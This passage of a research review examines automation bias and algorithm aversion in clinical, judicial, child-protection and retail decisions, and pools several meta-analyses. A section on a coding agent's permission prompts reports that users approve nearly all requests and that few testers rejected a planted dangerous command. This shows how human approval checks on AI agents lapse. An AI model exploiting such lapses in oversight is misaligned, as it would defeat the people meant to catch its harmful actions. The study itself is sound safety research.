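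The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one method of DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 judgements. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in the other 38, called negative consultations, they gave up a right answer. By this measure the switches made the experts less accurate overall, although the average error fell from about 14 percentage points without the AI to 12 with it.

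Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. But in many of the 560 judgements the AI was right and could not have caused a negative consultation, so the rate among those where it could have must be higher. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI, because experts who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI.

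Experts had 19 negative consultations under time pressure and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. The difference could easily be due to chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much. The study has better evidence that experts in a hurry rely more on the AI in general. Their reliance, measured with a version of weight on advice, averaged 54% under time pressure and 48% without it (p = 0.017).

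More experienced experts gave the AI less weight, by about 6 percentage points for each step on a four-step scale of years in practice. They may have resisted its errors, ignored its good advice, or both. Overall, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 74% when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 30% when it was further away. Part of that gap would have appeared even if they had ignored the AI, because a careful second estimate tends to be near the truth, and therefore near the AI's estimate when the AI is right.

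In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the same team examined cases where the AI made the same mistake as an expert. According to a summary in *What's the Difference?* (2026), pathologists became more attached to a wrong estimate when the AI's estimate matched it, but time pressure weakened this effect. Time pressure therefore does not worsen every form of overreliance.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

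*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

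The physicians scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, scores on those three fell by about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the AI prevented overreliance. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

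Warning physicians when the advice on a specific case may be wrong seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six vignettes. One group also saw the model's average benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate the advice was likely to be, based on ratings from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the advice.

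Greater scepticism towards all the advice probably can't explain that gain. Half of the advice was right, so physicians who rejected more of it indiscriminately would have lost at least as much as they gained. But three other models may detect planted errors more easily than a language model's natural mistakes, which those three might also make.

### Explanations as a safeguard

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether image-based explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

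With a standard model and explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points to about 77%. With a systematically biased model, it fell to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, and at best explanations undid about a fifth of the drop in accuracy. This supports Fok and Weld's doubt that explanations expose a model's faults often enough to matter. Jabbour thinks better explanation tools are needed, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

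An experiment led by Johns Hopkins University researchers compared two kinds of explanation. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all from the US, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right about six of them. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The researchers called this a global explanation, although it resembles the example-based explanations described earlier.

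| Explanation | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (typical X-ray) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The difference when the advice was right was clear, but the difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. Overall, physicians who saw boxes were right about 75.5% of the time, and those who saw typical X-rays about 70.5%. Copying the AI would have made them right 75% of the time.

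Physicians also accepted both correct and incorrect advice more quickly when it came with a box. This suggests that boxes helped at least partly by persuading them. Similarly, explanations in Vered's simulated radiology task made people faster without reducing overreliance. The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the effect. Everyone received advice with an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

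Which explanations worked better depended on both the physician's expertise and the AI's reported confidence. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the AI reported low confidence, while the other physicians did so only if it reported high confidence.

Written reasoning gave more promising results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's help as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone. The bare diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either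 gain could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their results for wrong advice do not support this. When both the diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output, which gave little or no reasoning. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%), which could explain much of the 7.2-point difference between these two groups. When the researchers analyzed only the cases that GPT-4 got consistently right or consistently wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

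Radiologists overrelied most on the ranked list, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. When the list's first diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong, radiologists adopted that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. The percentages for each format are imprecise because GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases.

### Doctors who gain little from a better AI

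Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Physicians who could use a language model as well as conventional resources did not score significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without the model. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 points.

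Physicians with the model could therefore have scored higher by adopting its answers, which suggests underreliance. But a chatbot's answers depend on what the user asks, so the physicians may not have received the same answers the researchers got when they tested the model alone. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a language model can do at length in seconds, so some of the model's advantage may reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses. To measure underreliance directly, the researchers would have to record the answers each physician received and how the physician used them.

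Rejecting correct advice does more harm as AI's lead over doctors in accuracy grows. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of a Microsoft system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

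Suppose a doctor uses this system on 100 of the very hard cases and is right 36% of the time after rejecting its advice. Catching all 17 of the AI's errors would add about six right diagnoses (36% of 17), but rejecting 30% of its 83 right answers would lose about 16 (64% of 25). If the doctor and the AI were each right 80% of the time, catching every error would add 16 right diagnoses, and rejecting 30% of the right answers would lose only about five. Scepticism that made sense with a weaker AI can therefore do more harm than good with a stronger one.

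The gap would probably be smaller for specialists, who normally handle such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. The study compared doctors with the AI. It did not compare doctors who used the AI with doctors who did not, and it did not test explanations, so it does not show how often doctors would reject the AI's correct answers, or whether an explanation would help them accept more of those answers without also accepting more of its errors.

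## Records and field experiments from workplaces and public agencies

Mistakes in workplaces and public agencies have consequences, whereas those in the trials with clinicians harmed nobody. The researchers in those trials also knew the right diagnosis, but in workplaces and agencies often nobody learns what the right decision would have been. People there may use the same system for months, long enough to form habits, and may have to answer to a supervisor or to voters. They also often have information the system lacks, such as what a caller said on the phone, so overriding its recommendation is more likely to be wise.

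### Judging an override without a known right answer

If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge orders detention instead, nobody finds out whether the algorithm was right, because the defendant has no chance to skip court or commit a crime outside. If the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the records show what happened. Researchers can therefore check only the overrides that led to release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees.

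Complete records would not settle the matter either, because a good decision may depend on more than the algorithm predicts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges in Virginia, who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The judges were lenient towards young defendants even though these defendants had high scores. A judge who thinks young people deserve shorter sentences can accept the prediction and still be lenient.

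### Two algorithms at a fashion company

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, report a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each store, and the company can see some of the results of those decisions in its sales.

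For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from an interpretable algorithm, a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine-learning model that they could not easily interpret. This model used patterns in 16 weeks of sales, along with information such as promotions and holidays.

The allocators accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model, and they performed better with it. When the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

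To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They propose two reasons. One is overconfident troubleshooting, in which people overrule an algorithm because they overestimate how well they understand it. In an invented example, a store sold 10, 12 and 17 handbags in the last three weeks, and the algorithm gives those weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. The weighted average is 14.1. An allocator can see that last week's 17 raised the figure, decide that it was a fluke and send fewer bags. Allocators often made up stories like this to connect the interpretable model's inputs to its output, but they had little basis for disputing the other model's output.

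The other reason is social proof, the tendency to follow others when unsure what to do. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the uninterpretable model, and this reassured them.

This is the clearest case in which showing people how a system reasons led them to rely on it too little. Field records seldom show that people should have accepted the advice they rejected, but here the lost sales showed it. The allocators were also doing their own jobs with real stock, unlike the people who departed from the eight-feature formula in the apartment-price experiments.

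Still, the Tapestry experiment did not test the effect of adding an explanation to otherwise identical advice. The two models differed in their data as well as in how easy they were to understand, and the three-week average did not account for promotions. An allocator who knew that a promotion was coming had a good reason to overrule it, although the poorer sales suggest that such reasons did not explain most of the overrides. The effect of colleagues' involvement is harder to rule out. DeStefano et al. attribute the result to the combination of that involvement and a model that allocators could not question, so the experiment does not show how much interpretability would matter by itself.

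Uncertainty about demand may also have encouraged the allocators to overrule the model. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that the best available decision can still look wrong in hindsight, which may make managers reluctant to use AI.

### Risk scores that a fault had made wrong

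A software fault once gave child-protection workers false risk scores, which researchers could not ethically have done themselves. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises hundreds of administrative records in a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of being removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

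The fault sometimes made the tool read items in a family's records as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the workers should have seen. Most matched or were close to the scores shown, but some differed enough to change whether a case received the mandatory label.

The workers used the tool but did not follow its scores automatically. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

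| What the worker saw | Cases | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Label was wrong | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score was right or too high | About 30% |

Later decisions supported the workers' choices. When workers investigated a case with a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, the social workers who visited the family opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases with scores in that range. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

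These figures do not prove that anyone noticed an error. A family with a falsely low score still had a worrying history, which the worker could read in the county's records or hear about from the caller. A worker who weighed the score alongside this other information would produce the same pattern without suspecting any particular score. This matters to designers because a second source of information, rather than skill at judging the tool, may have protected these families.

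The comparison also involves different families. Among cases that should have received the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Taken alone, this would mean the score had no effect on these cases, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced. Perhaps the fault mostly affected families with long records, whom workers would have investigated anyway.

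The tool displayed a score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original records. The second effect is plausible, since people in the fact-checking experiment opened fewer documents when they had an explanation. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people trained with it might be less skilled at reading the records.

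### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Bail judges in the United States often receive a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved on such a score when they overrode it. The law there requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy is a fairer standard for them than for sentencing judges or child-protection workers.

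Their method relies on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain, and the records of those people help the researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. The researchers then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which avoids penalising judges simply for being lenient. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants and 18% of those released commit misconduct. If the misconduct rate would have been 16% had the judge released the 70% with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides added two percentage points.

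On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it did and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so their override rates would not have identified them. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

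In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation either to impose cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The trial avoids the need to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released.

In a hypothetical example of how the trial works, each of two groups of 100 people contains the same unknown number, N, who would commit no crime if released without bail.

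| | Released without bail, no new crime | Released without bail, new crime | Needless bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55 | 15 | N − 55 |
| Judge with recommendation | 54 | 12 | N − 54 |

With the recommendation, three fewer people commit a crime after release and one more pays bail needlessly. The total number of errors falls by two whatever N is, because random assignment makes N the same in both groups, apart from chance.

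In the real trial, the recommendations did not make judges' decisions significantly more accurate. When judges did not see the recommendation, their decisions differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, which implies that judges overrode roughly a quarter of the recommendations they saw. In most of the other cases, they would have made the same decision without the recommendation, so the court's records alone could make judges appear to rely on the tool more than they did.

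Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the recommendations automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because it would have imposed more needless bail. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things, in different places and with different tools. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. A score can rank people well even if the threshold used with it is too strict.

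Another trial, in Utah, may allow a more direct check. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that the researchers there observed all the information judges had when they decided. The researchers can therefore compare people whose cases looked alike to the judge but who received different decisions, with less worry that the judge knew something the researchers did not.

### Blocking overrides

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a field experiment in which they blocked staff's proposed changes to an algorithm's decisions for some products and allowed them for others. Blocking the changes raised profits on average. Staff's changes did the most harm for the products where the researchers had predicted the most harm, so a company might do best to block only some changes.

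Removing human judgement does not always help. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive cases from either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points.

### Who answers for a mistake

People can also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

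De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. Elections hold judges accountable to voters, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Scrutiny can change how much people rely on an algorithm without making them better at deciding when to rely on it.

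### Approving a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

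Users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study, as summarised by the website jc-aiwiki, found that use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with at least 750. Yet the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as letting the agent work and stepping in when something seems unusual.

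Growing trust is only one possible reason for the rise in automatic approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, mentions that some users may be changing a default setting that never suited them. People who dislike working this way may also quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

Approving commands without review does not prove overreliance. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The 97% figure, like any agreement rate, also does not show whether the rejected commands were the harmful ones. Users may check the finished code instead of each step, or work where they can undo any damage. Reading hundreds of routine requests also takes time, and the theory about the effort of checking implies that it can be sensible to approve most of them unread.

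Demonstrating overreliance requires evidence that people approve actions they should have rejected. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This suggests that people pay less attention as approving becomes a habit, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

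The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, participants trusted nearly every plan, good or bad. People at work have their own goals and are affected by the result, so they have more reason to read a plan than participants in an experiment. But a rejection may just mean that the user wanted something different, and Anthropic's figures do not show whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones.

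### Where the field and the laboratory differ

Skitka's students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions in the flight simulator, and the hotline workers investigated 57% of the cases with a wrong mandatory label. The label may have misled the workers in only a small share of those cases, because they investigated about 45% of all cases and probably would have investigated a higher share of these fairly high-risk ones even without a label. Students without the aid had no comparable reason to carry out the wrong instructions.

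The judges' overrides fit the experiments on algorithm aversion better, since most people in both settings did worse when they chose their own judgment over a statistical model's. But one judge in ten did beat the model, whereas Dietvorst's participants had little chance of doing so because they had little information that the model lacked.

Experience may also explain why seeing how a model works had different effects. People shown the two-feature apartment formula followed it about as closely as people who could not see it, while Tapestry's allocators overruled the simple formula more often. The allocators had their own theory of the market for every store to compare with the formula, whereas most people who estimate apartment prices for an online experiment have no such theory.

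## Meta-analyses of how well people and AI perform together

Results differ between experiments partly because the tasks, participants and AI systems differ. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and to find which features of the experiments are associated with better or worse results. The largest meta-analyses on this subject pool measures of performance, such as the share of correct decisions, so they show how well people perform with AI but only indirectly whether people rely on it too much or too little.

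### How to read a pooled effect

Meta-analyses usually measure effects in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. If people score 70% on average without AI and 75% with it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, *g* is 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The same *g* can stand for different gains in accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. AI advice with explanations raised their accuracy by 8.9 points, which gives a *g* of 0.62. In Bansal's experiment with beer reviews, a gain of 6 points gives a *g* of 0.91, because participants' scores varied less.

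Heterogeneity is variation between experiments beyond what chance differences between samples would produce. Researchers often report it as I², the percentage of the variation in results that sampling error does not explain. When I² is high, the average is a poor guide to any particular system. In the 2022 meta-analysis, people with explained AI advice outperformed people alone by an average of 0.59, with an I² of 85%. The expected range for the true effect in a new experiment was −0.54 to 1.71, so explained advice could worsen performance in some settings.

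### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

| People with AI compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
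| People alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This is called "negative synergy" even if the pair did better than the weaker of the two.

Synergy also varied around the average, and little of that variation was due to sampling error (I² = 97.7%). The human-AI pair scored higher than either partner alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that involved a decision task and measured accuracy, although some of those differences will be due to chance.

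Synergy averaged −0.54 when the AI alone was better than the human alone, and 0.46 when the human was better. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, which pulled the overall average down. A simple average that gives the two situations equal weight would be about −0.04. The negative overall result is therefore partly due to which tasks and systems researchers chose to study.

One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with AI systems of equal accuracy. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

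How accurate people are without the AI also matters, because a human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. On the bird photographs, people were already more accurate than the AI, so they could beat both their own score and the AI's by correcting more mistakes than they introduced. On the hotel reviews, they had to gain 18 points to match the AI.

Some systems avoid the problem by dividing the work in advance instead of asking people to judge advice. Only three of the 106 experiments did this. In one, a model classified some images and gave people the ones it predicted they would classify better. The combined accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. These scored 5.5 out of 7, slightly worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote unaided.

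### The October 2026 update on generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar meta-analysis for generative AI. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation of 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (synergy of −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

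The synergy figure is based on far fewer effect sizes than the augmentation figure, because only 54 experiments, with 171 effect sizes, included a test of the AI alone. The two averages therefore describe largely different sets of experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may choose unusual tasks.

The fall in synergy from −0.23 to −0.35 could easily be due to chance. But it suggests that the rise found in the 2024 analysis, from an average of −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, has not continued. The figure may be lower because AI has improved. When the AI is better, people have to accept more of its advice just to match its performance, so synergy can fall even if they judge advice as well as before.

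Both analyses may overstate augmentation, the gain from working with AI over working alone. In both, smaller experiments reported larger gains, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. The update also counts gains in speed and creative quality, not only accuracy, and people can gain speed by accepting every answer without reading it.

AI agents carried out most of the update. They started with 1,759 papers and followed citations until they had 15,495. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the full texts, then extracted the results from those 420. The system repeats this process on a schedule, so the published averages will change as new studies appear.

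The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and had a model from a different company recheck 30 papers at each stage. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar mistakes. The earlier analysis, which people carried out by hand, provides some reassurance because it found the same pattern of augmentation without synergy.

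### Why explanations could increase augmentation without producing synergy

The two analyses seem to conflict on the effect of explanations. In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without, and augmentation was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the update, augmentation was greater when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

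Written reasons from a language model may be more helpful than the highlighted words and feature weights common in older research. But explanations could also have increased augmentation just by making people accept more advice. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, a person who copies the AI on a random share of cases will be more accurate on average than one working alone, even with no skill in choosing when to copy.

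| Share of cases copied | Accuracy of the pair | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0 points | −20 points |
| 50% | 70% | +10 points | −10 points |
| 75% | 75% | +15 points | −5 points |
| 100% | 80% | +20 points | 0 points |

If an explanation persuades the person to copy 75% of the answers instead of 50%, augmentation rises from 10 points to 15, but the pair still does worse than the AI, and even copying every answer would only match it. This is the pure persuasion case from the theory section. In one respect, the update fits the assumption that the AI is better than the person, since augmentation was largest where the AI outperformed people.

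If this account is right, explanations should also make synergy less negative, because in the table, copying the AI more brings the pair's performance closer to the AI's. The update reports no link between explanations and synergy, but with only 171 effect sizes, a real one could easily have gone undetected.

The analysis cannot show what caused the differences, because nobody randomly assigned explanations across the 420 papers. Experiments with explanations may also have had better AI, easier tasks or different participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues examined each feature separately. They also did not correct for the number of features they tested. They treat the differences as ideas to test in future experiments.

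### The same advice with and without an explanation

Comparing explained with unexplained advice within the same experiment avoids much of this problem. The 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues included 11 such comparisons, with 999 participants. Explanations improved performance by only 0.07, and the interval, from −0.15 to 0.30, included zero. Two of the 11 "explanations" were just confidence scores, but their effects were close to zero, so they hardly explain the small overall effect.

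*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) had more data for this comparison, from 27 articles and 7,706 participants. People with explained advice outperformed people with unexplained advice by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), or about one percentage point if individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points. They outperformed people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

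Even the gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect also varied with the type of explanation, from 0.11 for highlighted features to 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

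Explanations can change how people rely on AI even when they have little effect on average accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the small gain in accuracy came from people accepting correct advice more often, while they rejected wrong advice about as often as before. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, but much of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change. A meta-analysis of accuracy would record little or no effect in either experiment, although both give reason to worry about overreliance.

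### Feedback on the right answer

Berger and colleagues re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis for the effect of feedback. With explanations but no feedback, average synergy was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, there was little evidence that feedback made a difference.

They conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 effect sizes, from four studies, cover people who received both explanations and feedback. In one of these studies, Bansal's, people with the AI already outperformed both people alone and the AI alone without explanations, and adding explanations didn't help. Another, by Alufaisan and colleagues, also found that explanations gave no benefit beyond the AI's predictions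 alone, according to Schemmer and colleagues. These two studies don't support the idea that feedback made the explanations useful.

The positive average may instead reflect the tasks researchers chose. Bansal, for example, used an AI about as accurate as its users, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each of the original study characteristics in turn, and feedback kept its positive association every time. But this cannot rule out combinations of characteristics or features that nobody recorded. They also count 172 effect sizes with explanations, while the original analysis, whose coding they used, reports 142. This difference is unexplained.

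Their description of the experiments is more reliable than their estimate of the effect of feedback. Participants typically judged 30 cases. Of the 370 effect sizes, 332 came from studies with a single session, and none came from a field experiment. The 2024 averages therefore mostly describe people in their first hour or so with an unfamiliar system, unlike the hotline workers and judges in the previous section. Longer experience might not help, though. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn little when feedback is late or unreliable, as it often is in those jobs.

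### Studies of automation bias

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants but did not calculate an average effect. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, heat maps helped radiologists when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, the heat maps encouraged them to diagnose disease that was not there.

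Other studies in the review suggest that people's prior views affect whether they follow a machine's advice. In an experiment on decisions about teachers' contracts, participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative advice when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic background. Two further studies found no evidence of automation bias and pointed instead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People with this tendency would accept some wrong advice that fits their views and reject some correct advice that conflicts with them.

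The review cannot show whether overreliance is more common than underreliance. Romeo and Conti included only studies of automation bias or overreliance, and the most common measure was agreement with wrong advice, which cannot detect underreliance. They also left out conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations, including Bansal's experiments.

Getting people to check the AI's recommendations seemed to help most. In a study of personnel selection, people who checked them more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling participants that the AI might make errors led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not.

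### Could participants have known better?

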